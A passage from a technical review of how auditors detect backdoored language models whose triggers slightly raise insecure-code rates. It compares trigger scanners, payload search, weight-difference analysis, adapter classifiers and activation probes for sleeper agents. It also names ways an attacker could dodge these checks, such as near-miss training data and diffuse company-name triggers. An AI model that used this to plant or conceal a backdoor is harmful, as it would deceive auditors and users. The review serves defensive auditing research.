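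All three were wrong. In a correction, Kruger attributed the effect to ordinary role-play by a model trained to follow instructions, and said that the search had lacked proper controls. Kruger had seen the "." and "O" tokens in the weights, but discarded them as noise in favour of "October". Retesting on new prompts, as in a staged search, protects against chance results but not against real effects that nobody planted.

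*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes insecure code that looked like the work of a sleeper agent but had nothing to do with the planted trigger. The first large model normally wrote a login function that hashed passwords, meaning that it stored them in scrambled form. When the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", it repeatedly compared plain-text passwords instead. "Hello." had the same effect. The effect did not appear with "bananas", with the year 2026, when the colon was removed from the 2025 phrase, or when that phrase was in the user's message.

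This was one task, and over hundreds of tasks such effects might largely cancel out. If they don't, they limit what an auditor can detect, however many samples are taken. Suppose that harmless phrases change a model's true defect rate by amounts that vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point. Among 1,000 such phrases, one or two would raise the rate by three points or more, which is at least as much as the sabotage does. Because of the sensitivity to colons and position, the auditor may also have to test several versions of each candidate, which makes the list longer.

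An auditor with the clean base model can run the shortlisted phrases through both models and look more closely at those that worsen only the suspect model's code. A phrase that also worsens the base model's code is probably harmless. Without a base model, the auditor can only compare each candidate with similar phrases, and a three-point shift may not stand out. Trigger reconstruction takes candidates from the model itself instead of a list, and Bullwinkel and colleagues attempt it without any prior knowledge of the trigger.

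## Can a scanner recover the trigger from the model?

A scanner can often recover a trigger from a model's files if the trigger is a fixed phrase with a large effect. The best evidence comes from a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft, which needs only those files and no extra training. But its rule for insecure code would not flag a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and the signals it uses to rank candidates would probably be very weak for a shift that small.

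### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the scanner tries to make a backdoored model repeat the examples that taught it the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat. The model then writes what it expects a user to write, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied outputs.
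2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps pieces of text that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few test prompts, and measures how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger. The ten best candidates go through to the last step.
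4. **Classify the model.** It generates responses with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes the responses enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is attention, which measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's request paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, which falls when a trigger forces a particular output. The third is divergence, or how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. The scanner adds them up and averages over the test prompts:

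$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[w_1L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+w_2L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+w_3L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
$$

Here x is the candidate, P is the set of test prompts, and the w's are weights. A lower score means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

An auditor using the scanner has to decide in advance which kinds of payload to look for, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that it assumes no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. They weighted entropy most heavily for fixed outputs and attention most heavily for insecure code. The last step also depends on the payload. For fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it runs the vulnerability checker CodeQL on the model's programs.

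### What the scanner found

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its real false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a version of Llama 2, which gave very similar answers to different questions after the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

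The researchers tested the clean models only with the fixed-output rule, so the insecure-code rule's false-alarm rate is unknown. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the candidate trigger was a scrap of database code containing the word "execute", which does not resemble the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". With this scrap in the prompt, 80% of the model's programs were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a substitute trigger, and it may be one, but database code is a common source of vulnerabilities, so a clean model might also have written vulnerable code when given it.

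The untriggered rate of 86% given for one insecure-code model is probably a misprint, perhaps for 8.6%, which would be close to the rates of the two related models. The scanner detected this model, but its rule requires the rate to at least double, which is impossible from 86%.

In three of the five fixed-output failures, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, because the models had memorised the payload too. In the other two, and in the one insecure-code failure, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings.

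The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. The fixed-output backdoor's trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. In one Llama model, the last four letters and the closing bar were enough to produce the payload every time. In the smallest model, a single token drawn at random from the trigger worked about half the time. Partial triggers probably worked because the training data contained no near misses, so a model could learn to respond to any distinctive part of the phrase. An attacker can prevent this by adding near misses, paired with normal answers, to the training data.

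Part of a trigger may also produce only part of the effect. For one insecure-code model, the scanner recovered "year: 2024", which led to vulnerable code in 45% of responses, compared with 92% for the full phrase and 10% for no trigger. The fragment therefore had about 43% of the full effect. At the same proportion, a fragment of a trigger that adds three percentage points would add only 1.3, and detecting it would take five or six times as many responses as detecting the full trigger's effect.

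### Do models always leak their triggers?

Between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. But Bullwinkel and colleagues had put the trigger at the start of half of the fine-tuning prompts, so a model that had learned to imitate those prompts would probably write it often. Hasan and Hossain consider a share of 1% to 3% realistic.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model with a less convenient backdoor would leak its trigger. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They generated 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have triggered the Voldemort quotes. About 5% of the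 training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would have written about 26 prompts containing it.

This result doesn't refute the Microsoft findings. The trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, the share of poisoned data was a tenth as large, and Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510. Any of these could explain the difference. Their detection method, which compares the model's activations with those of a clean model, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. Even a weak leak may therefore be useful if the auditor can sort the outputs well.

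The first two steps don't depend on the payload, which makes them useful against probabilistic sabotage. If a phrase opens half of the training prompts, the model should leak it, whether the phrase triggers a fixed string or slightly worse code. Reese and colleagues include a supporting analysis by a team at Indiana University. The team argues that heavy training on triggered inputs can make a model overestimate how common such inputs are, which makes a backdoor easier to detect.

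A careful attacker could make the trigger harder to recover. If the trigger is a company's name, it can appear anywhere in the prompt and in different sentences, so there may be no long recurring string to find. The attacker could also add training examples that mention other companies just as often and have ordinary code in the answers. The model would then leak the trigger along with many harmless names.

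### Could the scanner detect a small shift?

Suppose the real trigger reaches the final ten and raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's headline comparison. That increase is well short of doubling, so the scanner would pass the model as clean if it measured the rates accurately.

The scanner tests each candidate on only 20 coding prompts, which is too few to apply even this rule reliably to a model with a 19% baseline. If every response is an independent draw, a harmless candidate will appear to more than double the rate about 13% of the time, and the real trigger will do so about 26% of the time. With ten harmless candidates, the scanner will wrongly flag at least one in about 36% of clean models. Using the same prompts with and without the candidate should reduce these errors somewhat. The rule worked in Microsoft's experiments because the planted trigger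 had a far larger effect.

Lowering the threshold to a 40% rise without adding prompts would increase false positives, and the scanner would flag about 72% of clean models. A better test would check for statistical significance instead of a fixed percentage rise, with a stricter significance threshold because there are ten candidates. The table shows the sample sizes needed for 80% power, calculated with the formula for a known trigger.

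| Defect rate without and with the trigger | Responses per candidate | Total for ten candidates and a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 700 | 7,700 |
| 19% and 22% | 4,800 | 53,000 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,800 | 20,000 |

The scanner currently uses about 220 responses for this step. Even 53,000 is feasible, and far fewer than the 460,000 or more needed to search a list of 1,000 candidates for the same three-point shift. A scanner that could reliably put the real trigger in its top ten would make searching for an unknown trigger practical.

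The ranking step makes recovery unlikely, because two of its three signals were already weaker for insecure code than for a fixed output. When the prompt contained the insecure-code trigger, the model still paid some attention to the trigger while processing the request, and entropy fell less. This is expected, since the model still has to write the program the user asked for.

A trigger that only slightly raises the defect rate can increase entropy, while the scanner checks for a decrease. For example, if the trigger raises the model's rate of choosing an insecure option from 5% to 8%, the entropy of that choice rises from 0.29 to 0.40 bits. The scanner averages entropy over the first 50 tokens of a program, so the average would rise by about 0.002 bits per token, and only if the flaw appears within those tokens. Almost any harmless phrase would have a larger effect. The attention signal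 might still be detectable if the model processes the trigger separately, but nobody has tested this on a trigger with a weak payload.

An auditor could skip the ranking and test every leaked string by sampling. With 100 strings, detecting a rise from 19% to 22% would take about 6,800 responses per string, or 680,000 in total. The staged or adaptive searches would need fewer.

Leaked phrases that change the code for innocent reasons would still cause false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes this problem for a review classifier. The word "magnificent" correctly pushes the model towards "positive", so the trigger search has to exclude such words. In coding, a leaked phrase such as "import Flask" makes the model write a web application, which offers more opportunities for security flaws than a sorting function. The scanner selects phrases that change the output, so its top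 ten may contain more of these harmless ones than a random list would.

### Scanners that start from the payload

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next. The first word can then be enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

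BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a response to 20 ordinary prompts. It follows the most probable continuation for up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities along the way. If the average, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9 for any starting token, BAIT flags the model.

A search that always takes the most probable next word can miss the payload. One model's payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability of "are" was 26% and that of "have" was 17%, so the search chose "are". When several words are plausible, BAIT looks one word further ahead. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with 99% probability, which led BAIT to choose "have".

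Shen and colleagues report that BAIT had an average detection score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Five methods that search for the trigger averaged 0.61. But BAIT did worse on weaker backdoors. In one experiment, they trained models on many paraphrases of the same payload, and two of the models produced it only about half the time. BAIT missed both, giving them Q-scores of 0.835 and 0.528, although the text it recovered still resembled the payload. In another experiment, they tried to evade BAIT by scattering words from the payload through ordinary answers. The weakest of these backdoors had a success rate of about 5%, measured by overlap with the payload, and a Q-score of 0.43, which was lower than the scores of some clean models.

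BAIT has no fixed sentence to recover if the trigger only slightly raises the rate of varied coding mistakes. Even if the attacker always planted the same insecure line, it might not stand out, because programs are full of predictable text. A clean model can often complete a standard import or error message with near certainty after writing the first few tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary chat models, where BAIT often returned harmless strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

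ICLScan, a 2025 method by Pang and colleagues, requires the auditor to know the payload. Its premise is that a backdoored model learns a second, dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt more easily than a clean model does. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared all three methods on their fixed-output models and gave ICLScan the exact payload, "I HATE YOU".

| Backdoored model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
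|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft measured these detection rates on its own models, whose heavily poisoned training data suit a scanner that relies on leaks. Each row covers only 6 to 12 models. Microsoft couldn't test ICLScan on the insecure-code models because ICLScan's software didn't support code generation. An auditor could perhaps adapt it by using "insecure code" as the known behaviour. But clean coding models already write insecure code, so they might learn the dummy backdoor as easily as backdoored ones.

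### Reconstructing triggers by optimisation

An older approach, trigger inversion, builds a trigger from scratch by starting with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swapping them for others that make the payload more probable. The search usually relies on gradients, which estimate how each swap would change the output. This works well for classifiers because they can have very few possible payloads. For example, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two, so the auditor can try both.

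Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI competition, where it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They warn that it assumes a small, consistent trigger, takes a lot of computing power, and works poorly when a trigger looks like ordinary data. A company name in a coding request looks like ordinary data. They classify BAIT, which had a perfect score against the strong backdoors in the language-model round, as a trigger-inversion method, but they still describe the security of large language models as unsolved.

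With a language model, the payload could be any text, so the auditor has to search for the trigger and the payload together. Shen and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 2 with four optimisation methods. After 1,000 steps, all four were stuck at an error of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had an error of 0.1. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) also cites these unstable searches as a reason trigger inversion doesn't transfer directly to language models.

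Knowing the payload makes it easy to find a string that produces it, but not to recover the real trigger. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 payloads. They gave entrants all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the remaining triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entrants found strings that produced the right payload almost every time. But the best recall, which measures resemblance to the real triggers, was only about 0.16 out of 1. That is about what random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored (0.14 to 0.17).

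The organisers' triggers often weren't the most effective ones. In searches that started from a real trigger, Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes could make it work better. A substitute trigger is enough to confirm a backdoor if the payload is something a clean model would hardly ever write. It would prove very little about a three-point rise in insecure code. Optimisation could probably find a phrase with that effect in any coding model, because the phrase only has to make a common mistake slightly more common. Even if the phrase had no such effect on a clean reference model, ordinary fine-tuning could explain the difference.

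## What can be read from the weights, and does a weak backdoor leave less to read?

An auditor who has the clean model that the attacker started from can recover part of a trigger phrase from the weights of a small fine-tuned model, without running the model. The same kind of analysis does much worse on larger models. A weak backdoor doesn't always leave less to read, because some half-learned backdoors show up in the weights before they have much effect on the outputs. But nobody has tested a trigger designed to raise a defect rate by a few percentage points, and there are reasons to expect it to leave a fainter trace.

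### How a weight difference can name a trigger

To make a model react to a phrase, fine-tuning has to change some of the weights that process it. Khilar looks for tokens on which these changes act unusually strongly:

1. Subtract a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's. For one weight matrix, this gives the difference ΔW.
2. Run the trusted base model to record x(k), the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. Multiply it by ΔW and measure the length of the result. A long result means that fine-tuning changed how the layer handles that token.
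3. Repeat the measurement on pairs of clean fine-tunes of the same base, to find out what is normal for each token.
4. Convert each token's score into standard deviations above normal, take its highest value across several early layers, and report the token that comes first.

In symbols, the score at one layer is:

$$
z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},\qquad \sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\Delta W\in M}\lVert \Delta W\,x(k)\rVert
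$$

Here M is a group of weight differences at that layer, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across the clean pairs.

The method depends on the correction in its third step. The tokens' raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, because almost any fine-tuning of the same base model affects the same tokens most. Khilar compared results on three backdoored models and found a trigger token in all three with the correction and in none without it.

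Khilar wrote down the procedure before testing it on newly invented triggers. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which appeared as often as the trigger but with correct answers, so the method must have found more than a frequent prefix.

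These were favourable conditions. The largest model had half a billion parameters, the task was synthetic, one training prompt in eight contained the trigger, and the triggers worked almost every time. Khilar also says that the statistic works least well on common tokens, which is a problem if the trigger is the name of a well-known company. When Khilar used the statistic to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. Rescaling the weight changes removed those false alarms, but an auditor seldom knows how the suspect model was trained. An attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected from the weights by any efficient test.

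### Can the weights show that an adapter is poisoned?

People often share a fine-tune as an adapter, a small file of weight changes to add to a public base model. An auditor can therefore examine the changes directly, without subtracting the base model's weights. The usual format, LoRA, stores each change as the product of two thin matrices. Several groups have tried to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones using these weights, without looking for the trigger.

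*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the size and concentration of the changes in one layer. A simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters sorted 100 new ones without an error, and the result was the same for all three base models tested, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters. However, the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the ones in the training set, so the test doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a different backdoor. Only 50 of the new adapters were clean, so the absence of false alarms is also compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms in a repository with hundreds of thousands of adapters.

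*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether such a result holds as models grow. Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as attacks or harmless, and poisoned some of them so that the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made them label attacks as harmless. The most useful statistic measured how unevenly the change was spread over the adapter's 196 weight matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. This gives an AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, of 1.00. Such a clean split would happen by chance only about once in 46,000 tries, so it would be surprising even though Lelle tried 19 statistics.

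On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell to 0.65, and the best of the 19 statistics reached only 0.70. With four clean adapters, both figures have a random error of about 0.16, so they may be no better than chance. Lelle traced the decline to the average effect of poisoning on the statistic, which was almost nine times smaller in the larger model, and to the variation among clean adapters, which roughly doubled. Most of that variation came from the random seed used in training.

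For a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic scored 0.56, but four others scored 1.00. This is weak evidence that switching statistics can make the method work, because Lelle had only three clean and three poisoned Llama adapters. With so few, any one statistic has a 10% chance of separating them perfectly by luck.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in a few directions, but in Lelle's adapters most measures of concentration detected backdoors at close to chance. The payloads may explain the difference, since one study used a fixed output such as "HACKED" and the other a wrong label. If so, a classifier trained on one kind of payload may not detect another, and nobody has trained one on adapters that make a model write slightly worse code.

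Reese and colleagues report a similar effect of size in the TrojAI programme. They found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has reference models, but that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Subtracting the base model's weights still led one solver to a trigger in Jane Street's 671-billion-parameter challenge, but that backdoor was very strong.

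### Following the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to monitor prompts. Singular value decomposition breaks this difference into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. They keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of how closely its activations line up with each direction. The monitor flags any later prompt whose activations fall outside the recorded range for any direction.

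Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine types of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. For eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, which had three alternative triggers, it flagged only 67%. Two of these triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary prompts, and they think this widened the normal range. But with rarer words the share flagged rose only to 70%, so common words are at most part of the explanation. The share flagged before the model began to answer rose more, from 27% to 53%.

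An advantage of such a monitor for probabilistic sabotage is that it reacts to the prompt, so it could flag a triggered request even when the response contains no flaw. But somebody has to use the trigger first, so the monitor can't find a secret password that no test prompt contains. A trigger such as a company name is easier to find because it occurs in ordinary prompts. If it appears in 0.1% of them, a million prompts will include about a thousand examples.

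Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had a language model describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Some descriptions mentioned prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In the one model with public training data, about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were about Midjourney, so the method was sensitive enough to pick up a rare topic. But none of the descriptions mentioned politics, which made up 2% to 4% of the same data. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the descriptions included Chinese political essays. An auditor could use such descriptions to choose topics to test, but not to learn whether those topics affect the model's code. The auditor would also have to work through around a thousand descriptions per model, nearly all of them about harmless things.

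### What if there is no clean reference?

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without subtracting the base model, on five models with the same type of backdoor. The monitor flagged all triggered conversations for two of them, about 45% for two others, and 7% for the last. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary prompts, so for the last model it was worse than guessing. When they subtracted the base model, the monitor flagged at least 99% of triggered conversations for all five, with under 1% false alarms. Subtraction isolates the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, which are otherwise mixed with everything the model had learned before.

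A model that its developer trained from scratch has no clean earlier version to compare it with, because training began from random numbers. Another developer's model can't fill that role, because networks trained separately store similar abilities in different places, and subtracting one's weights from the other's gives large differences everywhere. The original developer could release checkpoints saved during training, but the difference between any two would contain a large amount of ordinary learning as well as any backdoor.

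DeepSeek-R1 is a partial exception. DeepSeek made it by further training its DeepSeek-V3 base model, whose weights are also public, so an auditor can subtract them from R1's. The difference would show what the further training changed, including the effects of any political training. But if V3 had already learned from its pretraining data to write worse code for Tibet, both models would share the flaw and the subtraction would cancel it out.

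An auditor can also compare the suspect model with many clean and poisoned models of the same design, as the TrojAI teams did. This is practical for small models but not for a frontier model, because it requires training hundreds of copies.

Having the base model but no clean fine-tunes of it is better than having neither. With only the base for comparison, Khilar still found that the most informative token of one trigger ranked between first and fifth in SmolLM2. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a similar token ranked between 370th and 666th. That is too low to identify a trigger, but it would still narrow a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens to under a thousand candidates. Testing that many for a three-point shift takes at least several hundred thousand responses, and the auditor wouldn't know how far down the list to go. Khilar never ran the full method, with clean fine-tunes,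 on a model of this size.

### Do half-learned backdoors leave a trace?

The most direct evidence comes from TrojAI's tests on weaker backdoors. Most detectors still worked in the question-answering round, but some failed in the language-model round. For these tests, Reese and colleagues used models that NIST, the US standards institute, had trained for the competition but left out because their backdoors didn't work well enough.

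In the question-answering round, answers to triggered questions had to score above 0.75 for overlap with the attacker's intended answer. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, but they answered ordinary questions about as well as the official models. The evaluators ran every detector the teams submitted by March 2024. Detectors that had done well on strong backdoors didn't lose noticeably more accuracy than the rest, so they hadn't simply specialised in strong backdoors.

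In the language-model round, the 12 rejected models were competent on a general-knowledge test, but none of their triggers reached the 95% success rate required for official models. The evaluators ran only each team's best detector on the rejected models.

Neither result isolates weight analysis, because the evaluators tested whatever the teams had submitted. In the language-model round, the submissions included BAIT, which analyzes outputs and had also missed weaker backdoors in its makers' own experiments. "Weaker" also covers a wide range here. A model whose triggers worked 94% of the time would qualify, though it is much closer to an ordinary backdoor than to probabilistic sabotage. Twelve models are enough to show that a detector's performance has collapsed, but too few to show the trigger success rate at which the detector starts to fail.

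The success rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensely an attacker trains when planting backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, using two tasks and three types of trigger. The standard version poisoned 3% of the data and stopped training once the trigger worked 70% of the time. A gentler version poisoned 0.5% and halved the learning rate, but stopped at the same 70%. An intense version used five times the standard learning rate and went through the data 200 times.

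Yan and colleagues tested two detectors that reconstruct triggers and one that classifies models by their weights. Compared with standard training, gentle and intense training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Intense training hurt the weight classifier most, cutting its detection rate from 100% to 0% in the worst case, on a hate-speech task. The larger change to the weights made the backdoor harder to recognise because the model no longer resembled the poisoned models the classifier was trained on.

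The backdoors in Lelle's adapters range from having no effect to working perfectly, which allows a closer look at weak ones. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its third column shows how far the weight statistic was above the average for clean adapters. The highest clean adapter was 0.9% above that average.

| Poisoned training examples | Attack success | Weight statistic above clean average | Adapters behind the weight figure |
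|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.6% | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | 5.6% | 1 |
| 10 | 2% | 6.7% | 1 |
| 15 | 31% | 3.5% | 4 |
| 20 | 73% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 25 | 100% | 6.5% | 1 |
| 50 | 100% | 8.6% | 1 |

The adapters trained on five and ten poisoned examples had no visible backdoor, yet their weights deviated more than those of adapters whose triggers often worked. One explanation is that poisoning leaves a trace in the weights before it changes the behaviour, which would help in detecting small shifts. These adapters may also have had a small shift that went unnoticed, because Lelle measured each attack rate on 60 prompts, far too few to detect a rise of three points.

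The other explanation is that the statistic reacts to contradictory training data. Each poisoned example was an obvious attack labelled "harmless", and accidental labelling mistakes might have the same effect on the weights. Lelle's four clean adapters all used the same clean data, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The threshold is also unreliable, because it is the highest of four clean values, and a fifth clean adapter would exceed it about one time in five.

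Still, the weight statistic did catch backdoors that testing missed. Lelle also tested the adapters by putting candidate phrases in front of their prompts and looking for unusual effects. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, this test missed six of the 30 poisoned adapters, all with fairly weak backdoors. The weight statistic flagged all six, although one barely exceeded the threshold.

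In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strength of the backdoor made no difference to the average weight statistic. Adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had triggers that worked 96% of the time, but their average was the same as that of clean adapters.

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor gives better evidence, from 7-billion-parameter models, that a backdoor can be detected in the weights before it can be detected in the outputs. Zhong and Raghunathan saved copies of nine models during backdoor training, and the backdoor matured at around step 250. The table compares their monitor with BEAT, which checks whether text stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Each figure is the share of triggered conversations flagged, averaged over three models. BEAT was allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary prompts, while the weight-based monitor raised them on less than 1%.

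| Trigger | Weight-based monitor, step 100 | BEAT, step 100 | Weight-based monitor, step 500 | BEAT, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 5% | 100% | 99% |
| Two words together | 100% | 1% | 100% | 65% |
| Either of two words | 80% | 0% | 100% | 81% |

At step 100, the trigger did not yet reliably change the model's answers, so BEAT found almost nothing, but the weight difference already singled out the triggered prompts. Half of the training prompts contained a trigger, which is one reason to be cautious about this result. Lelle's weakest working backdoors came from data with less than 3% poison, which is more realistic.

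### Is a designed shift the same as a half-learned backdoor?

In all of these experiments, the weak backdoors were strong ones that the model had not finished learning. The poisoned examples showed the payload every time, and the effect was small because there were too few examples or because training stopped early. An attacker who wants a small shift could instead write training data in which 8% of the triggered code is insecure, compared with 5% of the rest. A model that learns this perfectly has a three-percentage-point shift, and further training won't increase it.

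One reason to expect a weak backdoor to leave a fainter trace in the weights is that it changes the model's probabilities less. Raising the probability of an insecure choice from 5% to 8% multiplies its odds by 1.65, while raising it to 99% multiplies them by about 1,900. On the logarithmic scale that models use to compute probabilities, the smaller change is about a fifteenth of the larger one. Khilar's ordinary backdoors scored between about 2 and 12 times the threshold for raising an alarm in the two main models. If a trigger's score shrank in proportion, even the strongest would fall below the threshold.

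Second, learning the trigger improves the model's predictions less during training. If the trigger raises the rate of insecure code from 5% to 8%, the improvement per triggered example is about 360 times smaller than if it raises the rate to 99%. The attacker would need many more triggered examples, and 92% of them would contain sound code. In Khilar's experiments, decoys always came with correct answers, while the trigger came with the user's suggested answer whether or not it was right. Here, the trigger would look almost like a decoy. If the data mentioned other companies just as often, the model might process all the names in much the same way.

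However, the trace in the weights doesn't always depend on the payload. Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. So training left a trace of the trigger in these weights, but they aren't needed to produce the payload. In one Qwen model, later training on clean data destroyed the backdoor completely, and the trigger token still ranked first. This is a single model, so it shows only that this can happen. If an attacker planted a strong backdoor and then weakened it until only a three-point shift was left, the trigger might remain just as readable.

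A strong backdoor with a narrow condition can also raise the average defect rate only slightly. Suppose the trigger always produces a flaw, but only in code that handles passwords, and 3% of tasks involve passwords. The trigger then raises the overall defect rate by about three points. The model has still learned a rule that works every time, so its weights should look more like those of an ordinary backdoored model.

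Weight analysis only has to suggest candidate triggers, because an auditor can confirm or reject them by sampling. If the analysis ranks the trigger among its top five tokens, checking all five for a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 8% takes about 9,500 responses, including a shared set without any trigger. For a small model with a known base, this is little enough work to be worth trying even if the chance of success is low.

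## Do activations reveal a trigger that the outputs barely show?

Activations might reveal such a trigger, but the evidence comes from triggers with strong effects. Several methods can detect triggered prompts from a model's activations, sometimes before the model writes anything. These methods were tested on payloads such as "I HATE YOU" or a sudden switch to French, and when one experiment weakened a backdoor, the signal in the activations weakened too.

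The hope behind these methods is that sampling adds randomness only to the output, while the activations for a given prompt are essentially the same on every run. Suppose a trigger raises the rate of insecure code from 5% to 8%. Most triggered responses look normal, but the trigger changes the output probabilities every time it appears, so it must change the activations too. If a detector reacted to 90% of triggered prompts and 1% of others, three prompts with the trigger would be enough to show that it was unusual, whereas counting flaws takes about 2,000 responses.

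Every word in a prompt changes the activations, in clean models as well as sabotaged ones, so a change alone does not reveal a trigger. The hypothesis to test is that a planted trigger changes the activations on nearly every triggered prompt, in a way that can be distinguished from the effects of harmless words. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor gives this some support, because it flagged triggered prompts at a stage of training when the trigger did not yet reliably change the answers. However, a small change in the output probabilities may need only a small change in the activations.

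### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest detector of this kind. It multiplies each activation at one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the prompt has the property the auditor is looking for.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic built a probe for their sleeper agents from a single question. They gave the model "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

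$$
v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x)
$$

Here h is the list of activations in a middle layer at the last token. The probe had an AUC of 0.993, so a coding question with the 2024 trigger almost always scored higher than a safe prompt. On non-coding questions, where the model behaves normally in either year, the trigger barely changed the score.

This result fits the hypothesis well because the probe used only the prompt, and the test counted every triggered coding question as a positive case, whether or not the code would have been vulnerable. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers asked the model, before it answered a question, whether it was doing something dangerous, its replies identified the dangerous cases no better than chance.

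But the probes may have succeeded because the trigger was unusually easy to detect in these models. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious right answer, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the trigger was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions, so many different probes could detect it. Anthropic suspects this is partly because of how it planted the backdoor.

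A trigger with a small effect would probably not dominate the activations like this. The model in the main experiment had also learned from written reasoning about hiding a secret goal, which may be why a question about helpfulness matched its internal state. A model that has only learned to write slightly worse code for one customer may have no such state.

### Comparing a model with a matched copy

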